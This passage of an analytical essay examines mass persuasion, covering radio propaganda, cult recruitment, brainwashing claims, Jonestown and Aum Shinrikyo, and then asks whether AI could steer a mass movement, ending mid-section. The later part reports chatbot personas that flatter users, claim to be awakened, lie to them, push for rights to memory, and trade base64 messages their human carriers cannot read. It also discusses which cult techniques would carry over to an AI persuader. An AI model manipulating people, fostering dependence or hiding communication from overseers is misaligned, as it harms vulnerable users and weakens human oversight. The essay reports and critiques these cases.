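The protests in Leipzig in 1989 looked like a cascade. About 70,000 people marched on 9 October, when many feared that the East German police would shoot. The police held back, and two weeks later more than 200,000 marched. *Threshold Models of Social Influence*, a 2009 review, suggests that people join partly because they want to belong to a cause and partly because they take a large turnout as a sign that it will succeed. In Leipzig, each peaceful march also showed that marching was safer than people had thought.

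An experiment in Hong Kong found the opposite effect. Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2019) asked students whether they planned to attend an anti-government protest and how many others they expected to go. The day before the protest, they told some of the students how many others were planning to attend. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had expected became less likely to go, perhaps because they thought they weren't needed. The march was held every year and was fairly safe, so protesters had less need of a large crowd for protection than in Leipzig. Exaggerating support can therefore keep people at home, and an organiser may not know in advance which effect to expect.

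### When a quarter of the group is enough

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested how large a committed minority must be to change what everyone else does. The experiment used ten online groups of about 20 people, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*. In each round, participants were paired up and shown a photograph of a face, and each suggested a name for it. They earned money if the names matched, so each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

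When the confederates made up less than 25% of a group, they converted almost nobody. At 25% or more, most or all of the other participants switched. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference. Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change* contrasts this with standard economic theory, in which 51% of a group would have to start the change.

A minority can win because people judge by a handful of recent partners. If a quarter of the group uses the new name, someone will occasionally meet several of its users in a row and switch. Each switch makes the new name slightly more common, so the next person is more likely to switch too. With too few confederates, those who switch soon go back to the old name.

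The 25% figure applies to this task. Nobody cared what the face was called, everybody earned money by agreeing, and changing the name carried no risk. Everyone could meet everyone else, and no rival group was defending the old name. Centola and colleagues expect the necessary share to vary with the setting. Even if 25% did apply elsewhere, a city of one million would need 250,000 people who never waver.

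### Hitler's speeches

The Nazi party won less than 3% of the vote in 1928 and more than 37% in July 1932. Many people have attributed this rise to Hitler's speeches, and several German states thought him dangerous enough to ban him from public speaking in the 1920s. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) tested this explanation with records of his 455 public appearances between March 1927 and March 1933, which drew at least 4.5 million people.

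They could not simply compare places he visited with places he did not, because he preferred populous areas and, once he began to travel by plane, areas near an airfield. They therefore paired visited counties with unvisited ones that he had been about equally likely to visit. A county counted as visited if its centre was within ten kilometres of a speech. They then compared how the Nazi vote had changed in each pair since the previous election.

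Most of the estimated effects of Hitler's visits were within one percentage point of zero, measured as a share of all eligible voters. Between September 1930 and July 1932, when the Nazi party made its largest gains, its vote grew slightly less in the places he visited. Repeated visits and larger audiences made no clear difference.

The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. The incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, limited the campaign to six days and hardly campaigned. Hitler hired a plane and made 21 appearances around the country. These appearances won him some votes, but far too few to beat Hindenburg.

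Hitler's early rallies may have done more to frighten opponents than to win supporters. In the 1930 election, his visits lowered local turnout by 2.4 percentage points, and the Communists seem to have suffered most. Selb and Munzert suggest that violence around the rallies kept some Communist voters at home.

The study measures only what a visit by Hitler added to the local Nazi vote, on top of leaflets, marches and other Nazi speakers. His speeches may also have brought in money and new members. If newspapers had spread the speeches' effect evenly across Germany, a comparison between counties would miss it, but most of the press was hostile and the party's own national paper had few readers. So the results are good evidence that Hitler's oratory did not win over the areas where he spoke, but weaker evidence about Nazi propaganda as a whole.

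### Radio before and after Hitler took power

Hitler had almost no access to radio before he became chancellor on 30 January 1933. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with better and worse radio reception, using signal strength to estimate how many people could listen. After the democratic government introduced political news that favoured its own side, Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with access to radio.

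Once Hitler was chancellor, radio broadcasts supported him. In the five weeks before the election of 5 March 1933, they reversed radio's earlier effect. Over the following months, they helped the Nazis recruit party members, and later they led more people to attack Jews or denounce them to the authorities.

The technology and most of the listeners were the same before and after January 1933, so the reversal is strong evidence that the content of radio broadcasts made a difference. But radio's influence was limited. The Nazis won 43.9% of the vote in March, short of a majority, even though radio broadcasts favored them and they controlled much of the police.

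### Father Coughlin

Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, built a radio audience in the tens of millions during the 1930s without state help. He first supported President Franklin Roosevelt, then turned against him, and later broadcast antisemitic propaganda and sympathised with fascism. Tianyi Wang (2021) estimated his influence from differences in radio reception caused by terrain.

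In the 1936 election, a county with one standard deviation more exposure to Coughlin's radio broadcasts gave Roosevelt roughly two percentage points less of its vote. More exposed places were also more likely to form a branch of the German American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation, and bought fewer war bonds during the Second World War.

This effect is larger than most of those found for Hitler's speeches, although the two studies measure exposure differently. Coughlin's listeners could hear him every week for years, while Hitler went only once to two-thirds of the places he visited before an election. But Coughlin found it easier to turn people against Roosevelt than to win votes for an alternative. He had promised nine million votes for William Lemke, the candidate of a new party that Coughlin had helped to found. Lemke received fewer than 900,000, under 2% of the total, and Roosevelt won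 46 of the 48 states.

### Rwanda's "hate radio"

In April 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority took over the government and organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority in about 100 days. The country's most popular radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), called Tutsis cockroaches and urged Hutus to exterminate them. Darryl Li writes in *Echoes of violence* (2004) that RTLM's broadcasts in many ways regulated the rhythm of the killing.

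Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how many people the station led to take part in the genocide. In Rwanda, a hill may block the signal to one village while another nearby receives it. He compared 1,065 villages with others in the same district, adjusting for their altitude and distance from the transmitter, and counted how many people from each the authorities later prosecuted for genocide crimes.

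Villages with full reception of RTLM had 62% to 69% more people prosecuted than villages with none. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 of the genocide's participants nationwide, or 10%, to the station. Reception of Rwanda's other national station, which was much less extreme, had no detectable effect, so the cause was probably RTLM's content rather than radio itself.

Most of the station's effect on the militias was indirect. It accounted for about 6,000 militia members in villages that could hear it and another 16,000 through its influence on neighbouring villages. Interviews with perpetrators suggest this was because the broadcasts persuaded a few members of the local elite, who then recruited others face to face.

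Prosecutions are an imperfect measure of violence because fewer witnesses could accuse the killers where few people survived. This would make the station's effect look smaller than it was. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore also used a household survey and found that women in villages with better reception had lost more of their children.

Other researchers doubt that the station mattered so much. In *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, a summary of his argument written for the free-speech group FIRE, Gordon Danning objects that the study measures who could receive RTLM rather than who listened to it. This is a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 51,000, but a weaker reason to think that the true effect was zero, which would leave unexplained why villages with better reception had more people prosecuted.

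Scott Straus (2007), who interviewed perpetrators, rejects the common view that RTLM was a primary cause of the genocide. He thinks its broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* points out that an estimate of the station's average effect cannot disprove this. Straus's view and the estimate could both be right, since 10% of the participants is a great many people but leaves most of the killing to other causes.

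### Why propaganda worked better in some places

Propaganda works best on people who already lean toward its message. Adena and colleagues found that Nazi radio stirred up the most hostility to Jews in areas with a long history of antisemitism, and backfired in areas with little such history. Father Coughlin had more influence in counties with more Catholics. Selb and Munzert recount that the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld followed voters in an Ohio county through the 1940 presidential race and found that the campaign mostly activated leanings they already had.

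All this supports Hoffer's doubts about the power of propaganda more than Le Bon's faith in the power of leaders. But activating an existing leaning can still be dangerous, because it may lead a man who already dislikes his neighbours to report them to the police, even if his opinions barely change.

Propaganda also works better when nobody can answer it. Before 1933, Hitler's opponents had the radio and most of the newspapers, and his speeches had a clear effect only in a six-day campaign in which his main rival barely campaigned. In Rwanda, newspapers reached few people in the countryside, and the other national radio station was largely inactive during the first weeks of the genocide. Coughlin's case shows that a broadcaster can shift votes without a monopoly, but also that this may achieve little when the other side is popular and free to reply.

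The most violent effects occurred where a state or militia stood ready to act. Denouncing a Jewish neighbour achieves little unless the police are willing to act on it. RTLM told its listeners that the government wanted Tutsis dead and would not punish anyone who killed them or took their property. Listeners had good reason to believe this because the government was already organising massacres. A station without government backing could not have given them the same assurance. Some may have joined the killing without changing their opinion of Tutsis, because they now knew that it was safe, profitable or even compulsory.

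These estimates don't measure the effects of economic conditions or weak institutions, because the studies compare places within one country during the same crisis. Selb and Munzert point to mass unemployment, distrust of the established parties and weak support for democracy as reasons for the Nazis' rise. A broadcaster can exploit such conditions but can seldom create them. Even in Rwanda, Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that about nine in ten participants would have taken part without RTLM.

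## What do cults and "brainwashing" cases show about control over members?

Radio broadcasters in Germany, America and Rwanda mostly influenced people who already leaned toward their views. Cults appear to do more, since they give ordinary people beliefs that almost nobody around them shares. The word "cult" is vague and usually derogatory, so many sociologists say "new religious movement" instead. In January 1979, two months after more than 900 members of the Peoples Temple died in Guyana, researchers asked residents of Washington, DC, about various such groups. More than a quarter disliked a group the researchers had made up, as Barker recounts in *Religious Movements* (1986).

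### How people join

The best-known account of joining comes from Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*. They drew on more than a year of observation inside a tiny group on the American West Coast that expected God to restore the Garden of Eden by 1967. They disguised its name, but it was the first American branch of the Unification Church, whose Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon, taught that he was the new Messiah. By mid-1963 the group had 21 converts. Lofland and Stark had full information on 15 of them, and all 15 met seven conditions:

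1. They had felt a strong tension for a long time, for example over a failed ambition or an unhappy marriage.
2. They looked to religion for an answer, and not to psychiatry or politics.
3. They had become religious seekers, dissatisfied with the ordinary churches.
4. They met the group at a turning point, such as a move, a business failure or the end of college.
5. They formed an emotional bond with at least one member.
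6. They had no close ties outside the group, or none strong enough to hold them back.
7. They spent time with members every day, usually by living with them.

People who met every condition except daily contact would profess the faith but do little for it. In one rural settlement, a housewife befriended the group's missionary, and then so did two of her neighbours, one neighbour's husband and his workmate. All five said they believed, but they did not give their time and money until many months later, after the missionary had moved into one of their homes.

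Converts often grew attached to members before they believed the doctrine, which several still found strange at that point. Lofland and Stark describe conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Ties outside the group could also keep someone from joining. A newly married student who was close to joining broke with the group for the sake of his wife, although he still thought its message was probably true and took months to stop believing it.

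The model fits these converts so well partly because Lofland and Stark built it from them. According to Breschel in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, Lofland later said he had not meant it for wider use. In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, Snow and Phillips (1980) tested the model on the American branch of Nichiren Shoshu, a Japanese Buddhist movement that Snow had joined as an observer for a year and a half. They found little support for the model as a whole, but concluded that conversion is very unlikely without emotional bonds and intensive contact with members.

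They were most sceptical about tension. In 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper, converts described having had an average of three personal problems each before they joined. But in a 1957 survey of American adults, 75% reported problems in raising their children and 19% had at some time felt close to a nervous breakdown. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether converts had been unusually troubled. Converts may also have come to see their old lives as worse once they had a faith that explained what had been wrong.

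In another paper from 1980, Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson examined how 330 members of Nichiren Shoshu had joined. Strangers had recruited only about 18% of them, although members regularly invited passers-by to meetings. Most of the rest came through friends, relatives and acquaintances. McAdam found a similar pattern among the Freedom Summer volunteers. Communal groups such as the Hare Krishna movement rely more on recruiting strangers, probably because people who move into a commune lose touch with the outsiders they know.

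These figures show where recruits came from but not how many people refused. Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge (1980) obtained both numbers from a Mormon mission in Washington state. About one in a thousand door-to-door calls led to a conversion, compared with half of the cases in which missionaries met someone at the home of a Mormon friend or relative. The friends had presumably invited people who were already interested, so friendship does not explain the whole difference. But the difference is large enough to suggest that a stranger, even with a good script, is much less likely to convert someone than a friend is.

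### Ninety per cent said no

By the mid-1970s many parents believed that the Unification Church had brainwashed their adult children. Some paid "deprogrammers" thousands of dollars to kidnap and hold them until they gave up the faith. Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, set out to learn how well the church's methods worked. *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* (Barker, 2011) describes two years of negotiation before she could begin on her own terms, which included independent funding and a complete list of British members. She chose people from the list at random for interviews that usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. Her surveys covered 224 members and 217 people who attended workshops, according to BRIN, a collection of British religious statistics.

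The brainwashing supposedly happened at the residential workshop. Barker followed more than a thousand people who attended one in the London area in 1979, and about 90% did not join. *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of Barker's book, reports that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. Of all those who visited one of the church's centres even once, fewer than one in 200 were still in the movement after two years.

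An American study of 104 people produced very similar results. In *Psychological induction into the large-group* (Galanter, 1980), 71% left after the opening two-day workshop and 9% joined at the end of the 21-day programme. The joiners felt no closer to the group than people who dropped out late, and accepted its creed no more fully, but they had weaker personal ties outside it, as Lofland and Stark would have expected.

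Barker concluded that the church's techniques were "neither irresistible nor irreversible". Most people who joined later left of their own accord, as did a large majority of the first children born to members. Barker's opponents called her an apologist for cults, and she did attend and defend conferences that the church paid for. But her central finding is a count of who joined and who left, which depends little on her sympathies, and Galanter's figures support it.

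The techniques still had some effect. Members never left a guest alone, showered guests with affection and gave them little time to think. Some also lied by omission, since 18% of American members learned only after joining that they belonged to Moon's church. People cannot freely choose a religion without knowing which one it is, so deception is a serious charge even if brainwashing is not. The church did not need unusually weak recruits either. Barker notes that psychological tests comparing converts with the general population have produced little evidence that converts are abnormal.

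Forty committed workers from 1,000 guests may be a good result for a recruiter. But this method produced slow growth because it relied on people who had already agreed to spend a weekend with the group, and looking after them took the full attention of several members. In *The Unification Church*, Barker (2018) doubts that the Western membership ever exceeded a few thousand in the late 1970s and 1980s, when the public imagined far more.

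### Prisoners in Korea and China

The idea that someone could forcibly replace a person's beliefs came from prisons. The American journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" in 1950 to describe how the Chinese Communists remade people's opinions. The word caught on during the Korean War, when captured American airmen confessed to dropping germ bombs and many people at home could think of no other explanation. The CIA took the idea seriously enough to run experiments with drugs and hypnosis.

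When the Korean War ended in 1953, 21 American prisoners refused to go home, though most of them later changed their minds. More than 4,000 others returned, so about one prisoner in 200 stayed. Collaboration was much more common, at about 15% by American military researchers' estimate, but a hungry prisoner could sign a petition to get extra food without believing it.

A prisoner's refusal to go home is also a poor measure of persuasion. About two-thirds of the Chinese prisoners in United Nations camps refused to return to Communist China. Many had fought for the Nationalists in the Chinese civil war, and anti-communist prisoners beat and sometimes killed men who wanted to go back. Prior loyalties and violence explain these refusals better than any indoctrination technique.

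The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed about 20 returning American soldiers in 1953, chosen more or less at random. They described captors who separated officers from their men, planted informers and held back letters from home unless the news was bad. These measures worked mainly by destroying trust between prisoners. In *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), Schein and two colleagues turned to a small group of American civilians who had been in Chinese prisons, and described a process with three stages:

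- **Unfreezing.** Interrogators and cellmates attack the prisoner's picture of himself until he can no longer hold on to it.
- **Changing.** He looks for a new way to see himself, often by copying someone who has already reformed.
- **Refreezing.** The people around him accept the new self and reward it, so it becomes stable.

Schein thought the strongest influence on a prisoner was his identification with a more reformed cellmate. Lofland and Stark cite this finding to support their own emphasis on friendship. But the prisoner could not choose his companions or leave the cell, whereas a guest at a Unification workshop could go home.

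Robert Jay Lifton, an American psychiatrist, interviewed 40 people in Hong Kong in the mid-1950s. Of these, 25 were Westerners whom the Chinese authorities had imprisoned and then expelled. The other 15 were Chinese who had gone through "thought reform", mostly in colleges, and had fled. His book *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) set out eight criteria for recognising such an environment:

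| Criterion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Milieu control | The group controls what members hear and whom they talk to |
| Mystical manipulation | Leaders stage events that seem spontaneous or divinely planned |
| Demand for purity | Members must meet a standard that nobody can reach |
| Cult of confession | Members confess constantly, sometimes to things they never did |
| Sacred science | Nobody may question the doctrine |
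| Loading the language | Stock phrases take the place of thought |
| Doctrine over person | Members must distrust any experience that contradicts the doctrine |
| Dispensing of existence | Outsiders have no real right to exist |

This list describes an environment, not its effects on people, though it is often used as a test for cults. Lifton had no comparison group. Everyone he interviewed had left China, so he could not study people who had been convinced by thought reform and stayed. His Chinese subjects had disliked it enough to flee, which could make thought reform look weaker than it was. But people who had suffered enough to talk to a psychiatrist for hours may have been more deeply affected than most, which could make it look stronger.

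Many of the Western prisoners had spent weeks in chains, with little sleep and with cellmates who denounced them day and night. They confessed, and some left prison confused or partly sympathetic to their captors, but Lifton counted hardly any as lasting converts.

### The dispute over cults

Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist who had worked with prisoners returning from Korea, became the best-known advocate of the view that cults could control members without imprisoning them, through deception, group pressure and guilt. She testified for former members who sued. Richardson, in *A Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About New Religious Movements*, objects that such theories served the interests of people such as members' parents, therapists and the leaders of competing religions. Those interests are a reason for caution, but they don't show that the theories are false.

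The evidence for the theory was a more serious problem. Barker points out that its supporters had seldom studied current members and relied mainly on people who had left, especially those who had been deprogrammed. Deprogrammed members condemn their old groups much more harshly than people who left on their own. Someone whose family paid to have them kidnapped and deprogrammed also has a strong reason to agree that they had lost their free will. Current members have the opposite incentive, so counts of how many people join and leave are more useful than either side's accounts.

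In 1983 the American Psychological Association asked Singer to chair a task force on Deceptive and Indirect Methods of Persuasion and Control, or DIMPAC. The task force submitted its report in late 1986. In May 1987 the association's Board of Social and Ethical Responsibility refused to endorse the report, saying it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed approach. The board added that it did not have enough information to take a position on whether brainwashing exists, though opponents of the theory have often treated the decision as a ruling that it does not. In a 1990 fraud case, a federal court in California refused to hear Singer's testimony on thought reform because scientists did not generally accept the theory.

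Singer's supporters replied to Barker's figures that nobody had ever claimed mind control worked on everyone, and that it could be real even if it failed on most people. They also considered 4% an impressive result, since only about 1% of the people at Billy Graham's Christian rallies came forward to declare their faith, and those people then went home to their jobs. The comparison is unfair because a person who sets aside a whole weekend is probably more interested than the average member of a stadium crowd. In any case, the number of people a group recruits does not show how much control it has over them.

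In the late 1990s, the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued for a narrower theory, in which brainwashing explains why some members stay, not why people join. In his account, a group puts a few chosen members through an intense process that raises their "exit costs". They may still want to leave, but leaving comes to seem like losing their friends, their purpose and their hope of salvation. The fact that 90% of workshop guests never joined therefore hardly weakens his theory.

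More importantly, most of the joiners left within two years. Zablocki could reply that the church had not put them through the full process, but if staying is the only sign of the process, members who leave can never count as evidence against the theory. A fair test would first record what a group did to each member and then check who left. Researchers would also have to separate the special obstacles to leaving that Zablocki had in mind from ordinary ones. A woman who has given a group her savings and married another member has good reasons to stay even if nobody has changed how she thinks.

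### Peoples Temple

Members of the Peoples Temple found it extremely hard to leave Jonestown, the group's settlement in the jungle of Guyana. Jim Jones, a Protestant minister, founded the Temple in Indiana in the 1950s and later moved it to California, where its support for racial equality and its care for the poor attracted thousands of people, many of them black. In 1977 most of the core members followed him to Guyana.

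The Temple's demands had grown over many years. In California, members gave up their wages, then their homes, and some signed blank pages or false confessions that Jones could use against them. In Guyana, his staff held their passports and censored their letters. People worked long days in the fields and sat through meetings late into the night, and loudspeakers broadcast Jones's voice at other times. The Temple expected them to report one another's complaints. Staff sedated some who tried to leave.

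On 18 November 1978, Peoples Temple gunmen killed Congressman Leo Ryan, who had come to investigate, and four other people at a nearby airstrip. A few hours later, Jim Jones and more than 900 of his followers were dead, most of them from cyanide. As Barker describes, the community had rehearsed the poisoning several times. The final request therefore resembled earlier ones that had turned out to be harmless, an extreme case of the foot-in-the-door effect.

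Many of the people who died at Jonestown had no choice, so "mass suicide" is a misleading name for what was at least partly mass murder. Nearly 300 of the dead were under 17, and adults squirted the poison into the babies' mouths with syringes before anyone else drank. Another 200 were over 65. Armed guards stood around the crowd, and doctors examined so few of the bodies that nobody knows how many of the adults died willingly.

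Two events from that day suggest that Jones's hold depended on shutting out alternatives. More than a dozen members asked to leave with Ryan once his visit offered a way out. Later, on a tape of the last meeting, a woman named Christine Miller argues that the children deserve to live, and others shout her down. In Asch's experiments a single ally greatly reduced conformity, but nobody on the tape defends Miller.

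### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began in 1984 as a yoga class in Tokyo run by Shoko Asahara, who later claimed to be a saviour. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. More than a thousand had become "renunciants", who gave Aum all their property, cut ties with their families and lived in its communes on little food and sleep. Aum's doctors gave some renunciants LSD during initiations, so that they took hallucinations for spiritual progress. The doctors also used sedatives to question people the leaders suspected of spying.

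Aum's crimes escalated gradually to mass murder. In 1988 a member died by accident during harsh ascetic training, and the leaders hid his death. The next year a follower who knew about it wanted to leave, so they had him killed. Later in 1989 members murdered a lawyer who represented followers' families, along with his wife and baby son. In March 1995 five members released sarin nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

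### Which ingredients need physical control?

Both groups combined the same seven elements, which accounts of "mind control" tend to treat as one technique. A human or machine persuader that can only send messages could supply only some of them.

| Ingredient | Peoples Temple | Aum Shinrikyo | Does it require physical control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Remote settlement, censored letters | Communes, broken family ties | Not to weaken outside ties, but yes to cut them all |
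| Dependence | Members gave up homes and incomes | Renunciants gave up all property | No, but someone must provide what members now lack |
| Escalating commitment | From donations to rehearsed suicide | From hiding a death to murder | No |
| Surveillance | Members informed on one another | Leaders questioned suspected spies | No, if members report on themselves or each other |
| Exhaustion | Long workdays and night meetings | Little food or sleep | Only if the person resists |
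| Drugs | Sedatives for some who tried to leave | LSD and sedatives | Someone must supply them, and force or trick anyone who refuses |
| Force | Armed guards | Confinement and murder | Yes |

A group can isolate someone partly through persuasion. A friend can talk someone into distrusting their family, and a person who lives alone and has just moved to a new city needs little persuading. But the student in Lofland and Stark's study had his wife at home, and she was enough to bring him back. To cut members off from everyone like her, a group usually has to control where they live.

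Physical control also makes dependence and surveillance much stronger. Someone may rely on a distant adviser for comfort or approval but can still buy food and pay rent without the adviser's permission. They may confess their doubts to the adviser every night, but the adviser can't physically punish them, as the people who heard such confessions in Jonestown could.

Escalating commitment is the cult method that transfers most easily to AI, because each step needs only a request and the person's memory of having agreed to the last one. People can also exhaust themselves willingly, for example by staying up all night for a cause or a conversation. The Unification Church workshops used methods like these, along with affection and partial isolation, without locking guests in. About one guest in 25 stayed in the movement for two years.

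The subway attack is the strongest evidence that control over members need not be physical. The five attackers included a heart surgeon and men with degrees in physics, and each boarded a train alone and could have walked away. But Asahara had watched thousands of followers for years, and he could choose from those who had already given up everything and obeyed every earlier order. The attackers also belonged to a group that had killed people for trying to leave.

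## Could AI start or steer a mass movement?

Most mass movements don't rely on physically confining their members. They need ideas, personal ties, visible numbers and organisers. A language model might write the doctrine, maintain a bond with each follower, simulate a crowd of supporters, or coordinate what people do. Models can write doctrine easily, and many people already use them for company. There is much less evidence that models can simulate a convincing crowd or get people to act together.

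### Writing a doctrine

At the end of January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people may only watch. An agent is a language model that can plan and use tools as well as write. Within four days, the site had 1.5 million registered accounts, over 62,000 posts and more than 2.3 million comments, according to *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026). An agent called RenBot took the title "The Shellbreaker" and announced a religion, Crustafarianism.

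It is unclear how much of this was the agents' own work. People make the bots, can give them a personality and decide to put them on the site (NPR, 2026). The security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million accounts. An owner may have asked for a religion, or set up an agent that was likely to start one.

A model can produce a creed in minutes, but creeds were never scarce. The converts Lofland and Stark studied grew attached to members first, and several joined while they still found the doctrine strange. The engineer Anthony Levandowski tried to found a church around an AI "Godhead" in 2017, according to Fortune's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming spiritual advisers for millions, data shows* (2026), and closed it within four years.

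A few AI-generated mythologies have human believers. Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* (2025) describes devotees who think they have discovered "quasi-autonomous mythological entities" inside language models. Their religion has a traded cryptocurrency, which gives holders a financial reason to promote the religion whether or not they believe in it.

### Spiralism

Spiralism is the best-documented case of a doctrine passing from chatbots to people. Adele Lopez, a software engineer, wanted to know what chatbots were doing with users who became psychotic. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes a larger group of users, most of them not psychotic, who posted online on behalf of chatbot personas.

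Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a small number over the next few months. Cases surged at the beginning of April, mainly among people using GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. They reported that their chatbot had "awakened". It now had a name, claimed to be self-aware, and wrote about spirals, recursion and an inner flame. Some users had begun with a prompt they found online, but in most cases the persona seems to have appeared without one. Lopez suspects that an update of 27 March caused the surge. Many people blamed a notoriously sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but that version dates from late April, after the surge had begun. Users also credited a feature that let ChatGPT remember past chats, though its official release on 10 April was slightly too late to explain the start of the surge.

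Users then introduced their persona on Reddit, usually with a short preface followed by a long statement written by the chatbot. They called the user and persona a "dyad", and many described the relationship as a romance or a friendship. They stopped posting about their earlier interests. By June and July, some had stopped writing and only copied text between the chatbot and the forum, which allowed two personas to exchange messages.

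Some users also took on projects for their persona:

- They published "seeds", short prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots.
- They saved "spores", longer descriptions of one persona that let them restore it or move it to another company's model.
- They set up forums, chat servers and websites.
- They posted manifestos, many of them explicitly meant to end up in the training data of future models.
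- They campaigned for AI rights, above all for a right to memory from one chat to the next.

So the ideas could spread from person to person, from one model to another when users copied and pasted text, and perhaps into later models through training. Some exchanges between personas switched to base64, a common text encoding that people cannot read at a glance, so the users who carried the messages probably no longer knew what they contained. This was weak secrecy, since Lopez simply decoded them. When she asked several models to interpret a message made of emoji and alchemical symbols, most produced long translations that agreed only on a vague gist.

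She judged that the people most likely to be affected were those who used psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, those with a mental illness, neurodivergence or a brain injury, and those interested in mysticism or pseudoscience. She was surprised that sexual or romantic role-play with chatbots did not seem to matter. She also found grandmothers, teenage boys, successful software developers and people who had once sneered at AI enthusiasts among those affected.

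### How good is the evidence?

Lopez read hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, over about a month. She used no AI because she did not want to risk sabotage. This was a serious effort by one person, and most later reports depend on it.

The study has several weaknesses. She looked for people who posted about their personas, so her sample was bound to include many who wanted to spread the word and to miss anyone who had the same experience but kept quiet. She had no comparison group, so she cannot show that mysticism or cannabis use was more common among these users than among others who discuss AI consciousness on Reddit. She also had very few transcripts of the original conversations, so it is hard to know whether the user or the model first brought up awakening, which matters a great deal for judging who was steering whom.

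Her own estimate has also changed. In 2025 she called projects "a very consistent development", but her 2026 follow-up, CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, puts them at about 30% of cases. That is still a high rate for something that takes so much work.

Lopez first guessed that there were 2,000 to 10,000 cases, and elsewhere allowed for tens of thousands. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) gives her later estimate of about 10,000 at one point in 2025, across Reddit, Substack, LinkedIn, Discord and X. ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users that autumn, so 10,000 would be roughly one case for every 80,000 of those users.

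Spiralism had a small audience. Summarising a report in The Verge, Brinsa (2026) writes in *A Religion With No Church* that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement and that some adherents seemed to be writing for future training data. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* quotes Rolling Stone's account of many believers working "in tandem" on Reddit and Discord. Some did, but Lopez found that most of the project forums had essentially one participant. The largest had 1,000 to 2,000 subscribers, and she assumed that most of them had no persona of their own.

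Spiralism does not meet the definition of a mass movement used here. Its followers shared a vocabulary and were often strongly committed to their own chatbot, but most had little commitment to one another.

### What is being copied?

Lopez compared the harmful cases to parasitism, in which one organism lives at the expense of another. She did not mean that the chatbot must intend this, since parasites such as tapeworms act without intent. In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas extended the comparison by arguing that the thing reproducing is a pattern of information that can exist in both models and people, and that the persona is one of its symptoms.

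A persona may therefore be gentle, and even sincere in wanting friendship, while the pattern that produces it spreads by wearing people out, so how nice a chatbot seems is a poor guide to whether it does harm. Douglas also borrowed from biology the idea that the way a parasite spreads affects how much it can harm its host and still spread.

| How the pattern spreads | What the user must do | Expected harm to the user |
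|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship | Keep returning for months | Low |
| Posts on forums | Stay well enough to keep posting | Higher |
| Text that enters training data | Upload it once | Highest |
| Messages between models | Little or nothing | Unclear |

Douglas predicted that distinct strains would appear, each suited to one route, and said that if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, this would count against strong selection. Nobody has published a count that settles the question. There is certainly more variety now, including apps that promise contact with a user's "higher self", but people designed those apps to sell subscriptions, so ordinary product development explains them without a theory of parasites.

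It is also unclear how much of this behaviour is copied. A reader of Lopez's article suggested that a seed might work like a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold in the same way. A prion passes on very little information because the other proteins could already take that shape. Lopez has since produced spiralist behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before the surge. Anthropic had also found that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other, tended to drift into spiritual language and spiral emoji. These results favour the prion explanation, in which models already have the tendency and a seed triggers it. If that is right, removing spiralist posts from training data would help less than Douglas and Lopez hope.

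### Why did people help?

The writer nostalgebraist, replying to Lopez, objected that her account left out what the users believed. If someone thinks a chatbot is a conscious being in distress, it is natural to post its messages and campaign for its rights. He called this "misguided altruism". He argued that describing it as infection is like explaining Christianity by how Bibles get copied, without mentioning that Christians think the Bible is true.

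Lopez accepted that altruism and curiosity played a part, but thought the chatbot had also given many users an inflated sense of their own importance, as early witnesses to a new era, and that this helped motivate them. Another reader suspected that the self-importance often came first and the chatbot only reinforced it. Lopez also replied that good motives don't settle the matter, because an ant infected by a mind-altering fungus might feel happy too.

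The two accounts are compatible, but the one based on belief better explains how people stopped. Lopez reports that users most often recovered after the chatbot told them a lie too blatant to accept. One user, who had believed for six months that his AI might be conscious, changed his mind when a newer Claude model challenged ChatGPT's claims and ChatGPT's persona gave way. If people act on a false belief, a good argument can change their minds, as happened with many conspiracy theories in Costello and colleagues' experiments.

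### A guru for each follower

One reason the Unification Church grew slowly is that each workshop guest took up the time of several members. A chatbot removes this limit because it can talk to every follower every night, and many people are willing to confide in one. *The Guru in Your Pocket* (Shipley, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice.

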